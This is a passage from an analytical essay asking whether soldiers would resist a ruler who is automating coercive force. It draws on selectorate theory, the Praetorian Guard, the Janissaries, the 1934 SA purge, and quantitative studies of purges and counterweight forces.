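Supporters also reconsider when they doubt that a ruler will last. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that people stay loyal because they expect rewards to continue, so a leader's serious illness can make them look for someone else to back. An automating ruler's enforcers have a similar reason to look elsewhere, since their rewards may stop. But unlike a dying ruler, he is becoming stronger, so they have to act while he still needs them.

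The ruler may act before his officers can refuse. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017), in *Political Succession*, add coups, revolutions and purges to the formal theory. In a 2022 study they test part of it by estimating each leader's risk of a coup or a revolution from health, experience, economic conditions and existing institutions, then checking whether those risks predict changes in how the country is governed. Leaders tend to widen their coalitions when they mainly fear the public and shrink them when they mainly fear a coup. The estimated risks predict institutional change at least as well as actual coups and revolutions do. If that holds for a ruler who is automating force, signs that his officers might refuse could lead him to remove them sooner, and a legislator counting on their refusal might never see it.

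### How much of the theory survives its critics

The statistics in *The Logic of Political Survival* have a serious flaw. The book tries to show that coalition size matters separately from democracy, but countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the book controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition and selectorate size couldn't predict. Anything that democracy and coalition size could both explain was therefore attributed to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of 70 results either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. In one corrected result, larger coalitions reduced government spending instead of increasing it.

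Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. This substantially restores support for the claim that leaders with large coalitions provide more public goods, but the colonel is relying on a different claim, that W/S affects loyalty. W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 in the book's data, so statistical tests can hardly separate their effects. Neither set of results covers soldiers deciding whether to change sides. The case for comparing a supporter's chances under each leader therefore rests mainly on the theory's reasoning, which the statistical error does not affect.

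Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, doubt that the new tests settle the matter, because the measures of W and S are so crude. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), they also question whether W and S mean much in autocracies with no effective formal rules for changing leaders. They call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. The worked example has the same weakness. With W at 5,000 for the challenger and 50 for the ruler, crossing over offers the better chance only if S is below 500,000, and nobody could say whether a real dictator's selectorate was 100,000 people or a million.

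Gallagher and Hanson's other main complaint is that the theory treats everyone in the selectorate as having the same preferences, so that only the coalition's size matters, not who is in it. They point out that China and North Korea have the same scores for W and S in nearly all the available data, yet China grew rapidly while North Korea stayed poor. They attribute China's change of course to reformers who gradually brought in officials who stood to gain from market policies, without much changing the size of the ruling group. For enforcers, this means that a ruler won't choose his fifty at random. If he can automate guard duty but not aircraft maintenance, a mechanic may have a much better chance of being kept than a colonel.

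The basic theory also largely ignores the danger that people outside the selectorate will revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add that danger in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, and in their revised model a threatened leader either restricts freedoms or provides more public goods. Gallagher and Hanson reply that the revised model still groups schools and roads with freedom of the press, so it can't account for a government that provides more schools and roads while restricting the press, as China's did.

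China's treatment of laid-off state workers weakens the argument that people outside a small coalition will be badly off. Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state-owned enterprises laid off more than 30 million people. Urban state workers had enjoyed lifetime employment and high status. In many cases of unrest, the authorities paid strikers their back wages and overdue pensions and arrested the organisers. A government might likewise pay a discarded colonel his pension but imprison him if he started talking to other colonels.

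All these models assume that supporters weigh their prospects before choosing a side. In *Trends in Political Science Research*, Song reviews studies of autocratic elites published between 2018 and 2025, and notes that recent ones give more weight to chance, routine and non-rational decisions. An officer who has obeyed orders for twenty years may keep obeying after the odds have turned against him, because nothing has prompted him to work them out.

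## What guards did when a replacement force was raised

An enforcer can hardly avoid thinking about his prospects once he sees the ruler training other men to do his job. Soldiers have faced this many times, though always with human replacements. Three examples are the Praetorian Guard of the Roman emperors, the Janissaries of the Ottoman Empire, and the SA, the Nazi Party's street fighters. The relevant questions in each case are what the ruler had promised his men, who was going to replace them, whether they saw it coming, and what they did about it.

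He would also have to distinguish replacement from ordinary broken promises. Guards often rebelled because a ruler hadn't paid them, even though nobody was threatening to replace them. They could punish the ruler because they were still armed and still guarding him. The colonel expects that by the time the ruler breaks a promise to him, he will no longer have a brigade to retaliate with.

### The unpaid price of deserting Nero

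The Praetorians were the emperor's bodyguard and the strongest armed force in the city of Rome, so an emperor they abandoned had little protection. In 68, provincial governors were in revolt and the emperor Nero was preparing to flee. One of the guard's two commanders, Nymphidius Sabinus, persuaded the men to declare for Galba, a governor in Spain. According to Plutarch's *Life of Galba*, he told them that Nero had already fled and promised each of them 7,500 drachmas, about ten years' pay.

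Galba hadn't made this promise. Plutarch thought nobody could have raised the money without doing far more harm than Nero had. The guardsmen seem to have partly understood this, because at first they would have settled for as much as Nero had given them. They even stayed loyal to Galba when Nymphidius tried to make himself emperor. They let Nymphidius into their camp, then chased him into a soldier's hut and killed him. But Galba paid them nothing, and said he enrolled his soldiers and did not buy them. Tacitus considered this a noble saying but a dangerous one for Galba, since nothing else about his rule matched it.

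In January 69, Galba passed over a former ally, Otho, and adopted another man as his heir. Otho had been preparing for some time by giving a gold coin to every guardsman on duty whenever he had Galba to dinner. Only 23 soldiers hailed him as emperor on the morning of his coup, but others joined them on the way to the camp, and nobody there resisted. Galba and his heir were killed that day. In Plutarch's view, Nymphidius's promise of money led to the deaths of both emperors, because the guards abandoned Nero to get it and killed Galba because they never did.

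Some of the guards were also worried about their jobs. Suetonius, in *The Life of Galba*, reports that Galba frightened the guard by discharging many men he suspected of supporting Nymphidius. He had also dismissed a separate unit of German bodyguards, who had served earlier emperors faithfully, and sent them home without a reward. When sailors whom Nero had made soldiers demanded that Galba recognise their legion, he sent cavalry to charge them. A guardsman who heard of this could reasonably have concluded that Galba was careless with people who had served his predecessors. Still, nobody was raising a new guard in January 69, and the ancient writers treat the money as the main grievance.

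Galba broke a promise to men he still depended on. A ruler who is automating force has no need to do that, because he can pay everyone on time until the machines are ready. The offer itself is closer to the colonel's situation, because Nymphidius made it on behalf of someone who had never agreed to it. The head of government in the invented case also sent someone else to make his offer, and could later deny having promised an estate.

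Three months after Galba's death, Vitellius, whom the legions on the Rhine had proclaimed emperor, defeated Otho. He dismissed the Praetorians who had backed Otho and filled sixteen new cohorts from his own troops. The dismissed men handed in their weapons. But when Vespasian, the commander in Judaea, challenged Vitellius later that year, many of them took up arms again on Vespasian's side, and he won. They couldn't have resisted Vitellius by themselves, but a rival who wanted experienced soldiers gave them a second chance. A rival who also had machines would not need to recruit a dismissed colonel.

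### Guards who had been paid and were still afraid

In 193 the guard killed the emperor Pertinax, although he had kept his promise to pay them. Conspirators had offered him the throne after strangling the emperor Commodus on the last evening of 192. Campbell, in *The Severan Dynasty*, calls Pertinax a wise choice, partly because he had commanded soldiers so often. Pertinax promised each guardsman 12,000 sesterces, whereas Nymphidius had offered about 30,000. Cassius Dio, who was a senator at the time and knew Pertinax, says in *Roman History* (1927 translation) that the new emperor found only a million sesterces in the treasury, so he sold Commodus's statues, horses and furniture, and paid the guard in full.

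The payment didn't settle the guardsmen's fears. In his first speech to them, Pertinax had said that much was wrong with the state and that he would put it right with their help. They took this to mean that he would abolish the privileges Commodus had given them. He then stopped them from plundering. Herodian, who lived through the period, writes in *History of the Roman Empire* (1961 translation) that the guardsmen were the only people unhappy with the new order, because they missed the violence and looting.

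Their commander, Laetus, had helped put Pertinax on the throne and felt he hadn't been rewarded enough. He began executing guardsmen and pretended the emperor had ordered it. The others thought they might be next, and about 200 of them marched on the palace. Dio believed Pertinax had enough loyal troops there to kill them all, but the emperor went out to talk to them instead. Most had already put their swords away when one man stabbed him, ending his reign after 87 days.

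Nobody was raising a new guard this time either. The men acted because they expected to be worse off under Pertinax, and Laetus had forged the most alarming evidence for it. Enforcers can only guess what a ruler will do with them, so they can act on a false rumour as easily as on a true report. A rival who wanted officers to refuse to serve a ruler who was replacing them with AI could spread false stories about purges, and the ruler could dismiss true stories as the rival's inventions.

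The guard then auctioned the empire. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, bid from inside the camp, while a rich senator, Didius Julianus, shouted his bids from outside the gates. When the price reached 20,000 sesterces per man, Julianus raised it by 5,000 in a single bid. He also warned the soldiers that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax. Dio says that both the money and this fear persuaded them, so the guardsmen were considering how the buyer would treat them afterwards as well as what he would pay. Julianus had no reason to punish them, but they gave less thought to whether he could stay in power, and he ruled for only 66 days.

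### How Severus separated the guard from its weapons

Three provincial governors, each with three legions of citizens and many foreign troops, now wanted the throne. Septimius Severus, who governed Pannonia on the Danube, was the quickest to march on Rome. Julianus had the Praetorians build fortifications, but Dio, who watched them, says that comfortable living had made them useless. They were tired and frightened when Severus promised them by letter that they would not be harmed if they kept the peace and handed over the men who had killed Pertinax. They arrested the killers, and the Senate condemned Julianus to death.

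In Herodian's account, Severus wrote privately to the officers of the rest of the guard and promised them rich rewards if they persuaded their men to obey him. He also sent the guardsmen an open letter that led them to expect they would remain the emperor's bodyguard. It told them to swear allegiance and come out to meet him unarmed, as they did when they escorted an emperor to a festival. They came in holiday uniform, carrying laurel branches. While they were cheering him, his soldiers surrounded them, tore off their belts and insignia, and drove them away. Severus swore to execute any of them he found within a hundred miles of Rome. He had already sent picked men to occupy the guard's camp, in case the guardsmen ran back for their weapons.

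Severus replaced the dismissed guardsmen with his own soldiers. Herodian says he chose the best men in his army. Cassius Dio adds that he filled later vacancies from all the legions, whereas earlier emperors had recruited only from Italy and a few provinces. According to Dio, this ruined the young men of Italy, who turned to robbery and gladiatorial fighting instead of army service. Dio probably exaggerated, since he disliked the rough provincial soldiers who now filled Rome. But his account suggests that a whole class of future recruits, and not only the dismissed guardsmen, lost a career.

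The guardsmen saw that they were in danger, but they wrongly thought Severus only wanted to punish a murder, so they gave him the murderers. He executed those men and let the others live, so he could have claimed to have kept the promise that Dio records. But he still took away the others' careers and their homes in Rome. Dio tells of one dismissed man who killed his horse because it would not stop following him, and then killed himself.

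By then the guard had very little bargaining power. Severus had a better army and didn't need the guard's services. The guard could still have made him fight for a fortified camp inside the capital, which he evidently wanted to avoid. The men gave up this last advantage when they left their weapons behind, in return for an expectation that nobody could enforce. They did so on the advice of their officers, whom they trusted. Severus could offer those few officers money instead of having to convince several thousand soldiers of his good faith.

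Severus also broke a formal guarantee to the Senate. He swore that he would not execute any senator, and had the Senate decree that an emperor who did so would be a public enemy, as would anyone who helped him. He then executed many senators, including the one who had drafted the decree. But he spared Priscus, an engineer who had designed most of the machines that defended Byzantium against his army. Severus wanted his skills, so he stopped his execution and used him in later sieges.

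### A guard that emperors were already phasing out

Around the end of the third century, emperors began to live away from Rome and rely on other bodyguard units. The Praetorians kept their camp and their pay, but the emperors no longer had much use for them. Galerius, one of several emperors who shared power, then cut the guard down further and taxed the city of Rome. Lactantius, in *Of the Manner in Which the Persecutors Died*, says only a few guardsmen remained there. In 306 those few killed some magistrates and proclaimed Maxentius emperor, and the crowd went along. Lactantius was a Christian who hated Galerius for persecuting his religion, so he had no reason to present the emperor's policies favorably.

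This is the Praetorian case closest to the colonel's. The men's numbers had already fallen, so they could see that they were becoming unnecessary, and they acted without waiting for another cut. Even with fewer men, they could make a difference because taxes had angered many other people in the city. Maxentius lived in Rome and needed a force there, so he had good reason to look after them.

Their new position lasted six years. In 312 Constantine defeated Maxentius just outside Rome, with the guard fighting on the losing side. Constantine then dissolved the guard, pulled down its camp and sent the survivors to distant postings. Backing Maxentius had spared the guardsmen a gradual decline, but it made their position depend on his. Six good years might still have been better than slow dismissal under Galerius, especially for an older guardsman.

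### Two sultans who could not replace the Janissaries

The Janissaries were the Ottoman sultan's standing infantry, founded in the fourteenth century. At first the state took Christian boys from their families and trained them as soldiers. By the seventeenth century, many Janissaries were married men with shops and trades, who passed their places on to their sons. Members were entitled to regular wages, legal privileges, and a gift of money from each new sultan. The corps had a large garrison in Constantinople, close to the palace, so a sultan who planned to do without it had to make his plans with its soldiers nearby.

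The Ottoman sultan Osman II failed to take the fortress of Khotyn from the Poles in 1621, and he blamed the Janissaries. The following spring, aged 17, he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca. Reports spread that this was a pretext, and that he meant to raise a new army in Anatolia and the Arab provinces and bring it back to replace the Janissaries. Historians still disagree about how definite this plan was.

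Before Osman could leave the capital, the Janissaries demanded that he give up the journey and hand over the advisers they blamed for it. He gave up the journey but kept the advisers. The rebels then broke into the palace, found his uncle Mustafa, the previous sultan, and put him back on the throne. They killed Osman on 20 May 1622.

The Janissaries had killed Sultan Osman to stop him raising a new army that did not yet have a single regiment and that he may never have planned. Whether he had planned it may not have mattered much to them, since waiting for proof meant waiting until he was out of reach with thousands of new soldiers. Abaza Mehmed, the governor of Erzurum in the east, then attacked Janissaries in Anatolia, claiming to avenge Osman, in a rebellion that went on for years. But the corps survived for another two centuries before a sultan destroyed it.

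Selim III raised a replacement force more openly. From the 1790s he built up the New Order, a separate force with European drill, its own barracks and its own treasury. By 1807 it had more than 20,000 men. The sultan hadn't abolished the Janissaries and still paid them, but they could see that the second infantry was meant to replace them. When he tried to set up New Order barracks in the Balkans in 1806, local magnates and Janissary garrisons joined forces to oppose him. He called his troops back to avoid a war, which showed his opponents that he would give way.

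In May 1807, auxiliary soldiers in the forts along the Bosphorus rebelled when officials tried to put them into New Order uniforms. They marched on the capital, and Janissaries joined them. Selim had thousands of trained troops who might have stopped the revolt, but a minister who sympathised with the rebels kept them in their barracks. Selim tried to save himself by disbanding the New Order, which left him defenceless and gave the rebels even less reason to compromise. The empire's chief religious authority ruled that Selim could lawfully be deposed, and the rebels made his cousin sultan as Mustafa IV.

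The New Order soldiers were the replacements, but they lost their posts without a battle because the ruler who had hired them bargained them away. An enforcer who joins the new force during a transition window can also be discarded if the ruler decides that the old force is more dangerous.

### What was different in 1826

In 1808 a provincial commander marched on the capital to restore Selim, but Mustafa had Selim killed, and Mahmud II came to the throne instead. The commander became Mahmud's chief minister and at once began to raise another new force. The Janissaries rebelled again within months, and the commander died in the fighting. Mahmud gave up the new troops. He also had Mustafa killed, leaving himself the only living male of the dynasty.

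He then waited almost eighteen years. He promoted Janissary officers who would cooperate with him and removed or executed others. He spent money on the artillery, put loyal men in charge of it, and won over senior clerics. Meanwhile the Janissaries made themselves unpopular in Constantinople and performed badly in the field. By 1826 the state was paying about 135,000 of them, but many never fought. When the government called the corps out for a campaign in 1810, only about 13,000 turned up.

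In May 1826, Mahmud announced a new drilled infantry unit. He presented it as a reform of the corps and planned to take about 150 men for it from each of the 51 battalions in the capital. Clerics approved the plan, and senior Janissary officers signed it. The plan offered some of the men places in the new unit at better pay, but the rest could work out what would probably happen to them once it existed. The Janissaries rebelled in the middle of June, within days of the first drill.

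Mahmud had prepared for this. He brought out the Prophet's banner, and religious students and townspeople gathered round it to help him. His gunners shelled the Janissaries' barracks and set them on fire. By commonly cited figures, 6,000 or more Janissaries died there or in the executions that followed, but estimates vary a good deal. Mahmud abolished the corps and only then raised the army that replaced it.

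The Janissaries foresaw their replacement in both 1807 and 1826 and rebelled both times, so foresight can't explain why only the first rebellion succeeded. In 1807 nobody in the capital with enough force to protect the sultan used it, but in 1826 the artillery did. The clerics had also changed sides by then, and their ruling mattered because it showed undecided people which side was lawful. The rebels of 1807 had a grown prince ready to take the throne, whereas Mahmud's only possible heirs in 1826 were small children. If the Janissaries had killed him, they would have had trouble finding another sultan.

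Timing also mattered. Selim's opponents watched a rival army grow for more than ten years before he was ready to use it against them, while Mahmud's had only a few weeks. Mahmud also won without needing the new infantry, because a few thousand gunners and an angry crowd were enough, although they could never have garrisoned an empire. The colonel's leverage could likewise run out early if one loyal branch of the armed forces is enough to keep the ruler in power when the officers refuse to serve.

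### The stormtroopers who expected to replace the army

The SA protected Nazi meetings in the 1920s and attacked the party's opponents in the street. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the government enrolled thousands of SA men as auxiliary police. They arrested and beat political enemies, which helped Hitler turn a coalition government into a dictatorship within months. By 1934 the SA had grown to about three million men, while the peace treaty after the First World War had limited the regular army to 100,000.

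SA members, many of them unemployed, expected jobs and a share of power from what they called a second revolution, though Hitler had never promised them anything as definite as 12,000 sesterces. Ernst Röhm, their chief of staff, wanted the SA to become the core of a new people's army and absorb the old one, so he thought of his men as the replacements. Hitler encouraged them to think he was grateful by taking Röhm into the cabinet in December 1933 and sending him a warm letter of thanks a few weeks later.

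But Hitler had more to gain from the generals. He wanted a professional army for the wars he was planning, and the army was the only institution in Germany that could have overthrown him. President Hindenburg was old and ill, and Hitler needed the army's support to take over his powers. In February 1934 he told Röhm and the generals that only the army would bear arms for the nation. Röhm signed an agreement accepting this but then insulted Hitler in private, and one of his subordinates, Viktor Lutze, reported what Röhm had said.

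Röhm had plenty of warning that he had lost the argument, but he doesn't seem to have thought his life was in danger. He agreed to send the whole SA on leave for July, went to a lakeside hotel for his health, and called his senior commanders there to meet Hitler. On the morning of 30 June, Hitler arrived with an armed escort and arrested them. Over three days, the SS, which was still formally part of the SA, and the Gestapo, the secret police, shot people across Germany, while the army supplied weapons and transport. The police caught one SA leader, Karl Ernst, on the way to his honeymoon. He reportedly died shouting "Heil Hitler", because he believed someone was staging a coup against Hitler.

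At least 85 people died, and some estimates go as high as 1,000. The victims included old political opponents as well as SA men. Lutze replaced Röhm as head of the SA. Hitler claimed that Röhm had been about to seize power, but historians have found no good evidence of such a plan, and Röhm had sent his men on leave, which he is unlikely to have done just before a coup.

Nearly all of the SA's three million members survived. The SA went on marching and collecting money, but its membership fell and it had much less influence. The killers went after the leaders, who could have organised resistance. So the value of life after replacement, D in the earlier calculation, was very different for different members. An ordinary stormtrooper who found work in the rearmament boom may have ended up no worse off than if he had never joined. A colonel who commands a brigade should probably expect to be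 treated more like Röhm's commanders than like their men.

Röhm made the understandable mistake of thinking that Hitler would keep him because of past service and friendship, and that the larger force would win. Hitler's concern was which force he would need next. The generals judged their position better in 1934, but the same reasoning applied to them later. Within four years Hitler had forced out the war minister and the army's commander-in-chief and taken direct control of the armed forces.

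### What the cases have in common

| Force and date | What the men had or expected | Who was to replace them | Did they see it coming? | What they did, and what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praetorians, 68–69 | 7,500 drachmas each, never paid | Nobody yet | They knew Galba wouldn't pay | Killed Galba and backed Otho |
| Praetorians, March 193 | 12,000 sesterces each, paid in full | Nobody | They feared execution and the loss of privileges | Killed Pertinax and sold the throne |
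| Praetorians, June 193 | Safety and a place in the new bodyguard | Severus's legionaries | They foresaw punishment but not dismissal | Came out unarmed and lost their posts |
| Praetorians, 306–312 | Their existing pay and camp | Other bodyguard units | Yes, after Galerius's cuts | Backed Maxentius until Constantine beat him and dissolved the guard |
| Janissaries, 1622 | Wages, gifts and privileges | A rumoured army from the provinces | Yes, if the rumour was true | Killed Osman II; the corps survived |
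| Janissaries, 1807 | Wages, gifts and privileges | The New Order | Yes, for over ten years | Joined a revolt that deposed Selim III |
| Janissaries, 1826 | Places for some in a new unit | A new drilled army | Yes, but with only weeks to act | Rebelled without allies; Mahmud II destroyed the corps |
| SA, 1934 | A share of power, perhaps the army's role | The regular army and the SS | Mostly not | Went on leave as ordered; the leaders died |

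Guards who acted while they were still armed, and who had another ruler to turn to, usually removed the ruler they feared. The colonel has such an alternative as long as the legislature exists, but he loses it if he helps dissolve the legislature. The guards who did worst either trusted the ruler until he had them surrounded or fought him without allies.

These cases should not comfort the legislator very much, because the guards were protecting their own positions. The Praetorian Guard killed Pertinax partly because he had stopped them from robbing people, and the Janissaries brought down a sultan who was trying to modernise his army. Both resembled the soldiers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, who overthrow a democracy that is going to disband them.

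The cases are also weak evidence of how often guards resist. Historians remember these episodes because emperors died in them. A unit that took its pensions and went home would have left a few lines in a pay record, and even a well-known peaceful example, such as the generals whom the Chinese emperor Song Taizu persuaded to retire, is famous mainly for being unusual. Counts of coups in countries that set up counterweight forces are a better guide than eight hand-picked episodes. No Praetorian or Janissary left an account of these events as well known as those of Dio and Plutarch, so what the men foresaw is mostly inferred by outsiders, many of whom despised them.

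These guards also faced a different choice from the colonel's. They had served for years when the threat appeared and had to choose between rebelling and waiting, while he can still refuse the ruler at the start. The history contains no clear example of a guard that refused to help a man into power because it expected him to replace it later. Perhaps nobody refused for that reason, or perhaps the would-be rulers who met such refusals never became famous.

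The biggest difference from replacement by AI is that each of these rulers replaced his guards with other people. The Praetorians whom Severus had recruited from his legions became as dangerous as the old ones, and in 222 their successors murdered the emperor Elagabalus. The Ottoman army that followed the Janissaries helped depose a sultan in 1876, and German army officers tried to kill Hitler in 1944. The new men needed wages and knew what had happened to the men before them, so a ruler had some reason to treat discarded soldiers decently where the new ones could see it. Severus is said to have advised his sons on his deathbed to enrich the soldiers and ignore everyone else. An owner would not need to pay or reassure machines that obeyed only him.

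## Whether a ruler would discard helpers he no longer needs

A few famous guards are too small a sample to show how often rulers turn on people who helped them. Political scientists have tried to count, using records of which officers and officials dictators removed, and when. None of those dictators had machines that could replace an army, so the results matter to the colonel only if the reasons behind the purges would still apply to a ruler who had such machines.

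### When dictators purge their officers

Purging officers is dangerous because they may strike back before they lose their commands. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister dismissed his army chief, and within 17 hours the army had arrested the prime minister. Sudduth (2016) proposes in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators wait to purge officers until the officers are temporarily weak. Everyone has seen that enough armed men support a dictator who has just taken power by a coup, so few will join a plot against him. He can use the next few years to remove rivals, including men who put him in power.

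Sudduth collected news reports of purges of military officers and security ministers under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. Sudduth used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an event. In their first year, dictators who had come to power by a coup had about three times the odds of purging that other dictators had. The odds were still about 2.4 times as high when Sudduth left out purges of people tied to the previous government to get a closer measure of purges of the dictator's own supporters. The difference faded over roughly six years. Dictators also purged more in years when their estimated risk of a coup was low for their country.

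The data omit purges that no newspaper reported, and Sudduth dropped ten countries, including North Korea, for lack of information. A bigger problem for the colonel is that Sudduth counted a removal only if the officer was popular enough to be a threat, had opposed the dictator's policies or was suspected of plotting. An officer dismissed just because the ruler no longer needed him would not count. So the study provides good evidence that dictators remove dangerous helpers when they safely can, but little about how they treat harmless ones.

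Sudduth suggests why that difference matters, using a mathematical model in which a dictator and his officers divide one unit of money and power. Suppose a successful coup would give the officers only 0.8, because fighting wastes the rest, and that a coup has a 20 per cent chance of success this year and a 50 per cent chance next year. Next year the dictator would have to give them 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to prevent a coup. If he purges some of them now, he lowers next year's chance. Rebelling now is worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the officers, so they will accept any purge that leaves them at least a 20 per cent chance next year. The dictator therefore purges until their chance falls to 20 per cent, which lets him give them 0.16 next year instead of 0.4 and keep the other 0.24.

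These officers tolerate the purge because they expect to recover some of their strength. If machines were going to cut their chance of a successful rebellion to zero next year, in the model they would rebel now. If they didn't, the dictator would have no reason to purge them afterwards, because they would already be powerless and a purge has downsides for him. Taken literally, the model predicts that a ruler with machines would offer them nothing, so the colonel would lose his pension but otherwise be left alone.

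### Which helpers they remove

Rulers seem less likely to discard helpers who are still useful. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000, all of which had come to power through coups that replaced a whole regime. Dictators were less likely to purge soldiers and security officials than civilians. Goldring and Matthews think this is because a dictator needs soldiers and security officials for protection against protesters and foreign enemies. But within this group, those who had played a leading part in the coup, and so had shown they were willing to overthrow a ruler, were significantly more likely to be purged than the rest.

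This is bad for the colonel, because by holding the roads he would join the more suspect group, and machines would later take away the usefulness that has protected soldiers in the past. However, the sample is small, and members of a ruling council are more important than brigade commanders. The data also supported only part of Goldring and Matthews's predicted ranking of who would be purged most.

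In one case, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in Iraq in 1968 with the help of two other officers, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash. Saddam Hussein, a fellow member of the ruling council, convinced al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning a coup. Al-Bakr removed al-Tikriti from his post and later exiled him. A year after the exile, an assassin killed al-Tikriti in Kuwait. Ammash lost his post too, but al-Bakr made him an ambassador. Neither man could easily have predicted which of them would be exiled and which would become an ambassador.

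*To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews 2021) covers 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020 and compares people who joined the leadership at the start with those who joined later. Dictators were more likely to purge the founders, who had bargained for their own share of power, filled their departments with their own people, and knew one another well enough to plot. There was also moderate evidence that dictators tended to imprison the founders they purged rather than exile or, especially, execute them. Goldring and Matthews reason that an exile can keep plotting, while an execution may provoke the victim's friends. A ruler with loyal machines would have less to fear from either, so he would have less reason to imprison a purged helper instead of exiling or killing him.

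*How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) uses data on dictatorships since 1946 to study the whole group that seizes power. Its members usually expect to share decisions afterwards, but the leader soon controls appointments and can ignore that understanding. He gathers more power if the group was already divided when it took over, because he can bargain with one faction at a time. Outsiders can't easily measure how divided a group was, so the estimates are rough. But the argument gives the colonel a reason to find out who else is in the plot, and how well they get on, before he relies on them to hold the ruler to his promises.

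### How soldiers react to a second force

How soldiers react when a ruler builds an alternative to them gives some idea of whether they trust him. Many rulers have created counterweight forces, such as presidential guards, militias and armed police outside the army's command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied the results in an article, *Preventing Coups d’état* (2018), and then in a 2020 book. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin says the data came from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories about security forces in 110 countries over fifty years.

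Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have counterweights, which are armed forces separate from the regular military. De Bruin found that this is mainly because some armed men resist, and less because plotters struggle to coordinate. Her book examines sixteen coup attempts, four of them successful. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she argues that members of a counterweight force resist because they expect the new regime to demote or disband them. The plotters can't credibly promise to keep them on, and this commitment problem helps the ruler.

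Counterweights do not, however, reduce the number of attempts. Creating a new one increases the odds of a coup attempt in the following year.

The second result is the nearest thing to statistical evidence on enforcers who face displacement. When a ruler creates a new force, it is a public and datable sign that he is building something that could do the existing soldiers' work. Those soldiers still have their weapons, and the new force usually needs time to become strong. If they feared displacement and realised that waiting would make it harder to stop, we would expect more coup attempts at that point. The purge studies can't show this, because they record what rulers do to their helpers, not what helpers do when they see a replacement coming.

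This evidence is not conclusive. As The Strategy Bridge notes, De Bruin could not rule out that rulers who already face a high risk of a coup are the ones who create counterweights. The soldiers may also have acted out of anger rather than foresight. De Bruin writes of resentment within the military, and an officer can resent losing money and status to a rival force without expecting to lose his job. Most counterweights exist to watch the army, and few rulers have meant them to replace it.

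The results for different kinds of force don't fit the displacement story well either. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, but De Bruin found no statistically significant link for presidential guards or militarised police. Yet armed police could take over much of what the colonel's brigade does in the capital, while an intelligence service can't even hold a road. Perhaps soldiers object more to being spied on than to being replaced. Her case studies are also mixed. Rulers in Cuba and Sierra Leone created paramilitary police and survived, but soldiers overthrew rulers who had created a presidential guard in Ghana and a militia in Mali.

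De Bruin studied traditional coups, in which people inside the state try to remove its ruler. She excluded self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes more power, and the colonel's head of government is planning a self-coup. De Bruin's data also can't show how often soldiers responded by resigning or working slowly, which would count as refusal here but not as a coup attempt.

### Why a very rich ruler might keep his word

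So far the ruler has had two reasons to turn on his helpers, to save money and to protect himself, but advanced automation could weaken both.

In a country that produces $1 trillion a year and has 500,000 soldiers and police, paying each of them a pension of $60,000 a year would cost $30 billion, or 3 per cent of output, which is a significant expense. If automation made the economy ten times as large, the same pensions would cost 0.3 per cent. The ruler could pay a thousand senior officers $1 million a year each for 0.01 per cent. He wouldn't need much of a reason to pay such small shares of output. He might feel grateful or want people to think well of him, or he might never get round to stopping the payments.

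The ruler doesn't have to be generous, because the colonel gains by serving as long as his life after replacement is worth more than about three quarters of an ordinary life.

Officers are dangerous to a ruler because other armed people might follow them. A retired general would have nobody to lead if the country were guarded by machines that obey only the ruler. Sudduth points out that dictators often purge in public to frighten other potential rivals, as Saddam Hussein did when he announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues. A ruler with no human forces would have few people left to frighten, which removes one reason to punish former helpers as well as one reason to reward them publicly.

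There is a little statistical support for this view. In Sudduth's data on dictatorships, doubling income per person went with about 15 per cent lower odds of a purge in a given year, with military spending and the type of regime held constant. But Sudduth included income only as a control, and richer countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways. These rulers also still needed soldiers, so the figure can't show how wealth would affect a ruler who no longer needed them.

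A ruler with abundant wealth would not necessarily discard helpers he no longer needs, because he could easily afford to keep them. It would be odd for someone who controls $10 trillion a year to ruin a harmless old man to save $1 million.

### Why the promise could still fail

People do break promises that would cost them almost nothing to keep, and abundance also means the ruler loses little by breaking his promise of a pension to the colonel. If nobody can punish him for stopping the payments, they may end for minor reasons. He may be grateful one year and irritated the next, or an official may close an old budget line without asking him. He may also not feel rich if he is racing a foreign rival to build more machines, and may begrudge every payment that doesn't help. So even if the ruler can easily afford the pension, the colonel has to predict one man's moods and priorities over several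 decades.

Former enforcers may also still be able to harm the ruler. The colonel would know who gave the order to close the roads, what the ruler told the officers and what happened to anyone who tried to get through. He could tell a foreign government, a court in another country or a rival inside the regime. He could also say, with some justice, that the ruler owed the colonel his power. A ruler who had just dissolved a legislature and still hoped for foreign recognition probably couldn't ignore all this, though a completely secure one could.

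Money does little to ease a ruler's fear that former helpers will plot against him, and a large pension might even make it worse by giving a former general the means to hire people. In their 2023 study, Goldring and Matthews describe sharing the spoils among fewer people as one benefit of a purge, but they argue that leading plotters are at greater risk because the dictator can't trust them. A false accusation can be enough to bring someone down, and al-Tikriti's removal began with one man's claim about his intentions. A ruler with good surveillance might know better than al-Bakr did who was really plotting. He could then safely leave innocent people alone, though they would live under permanent watch.

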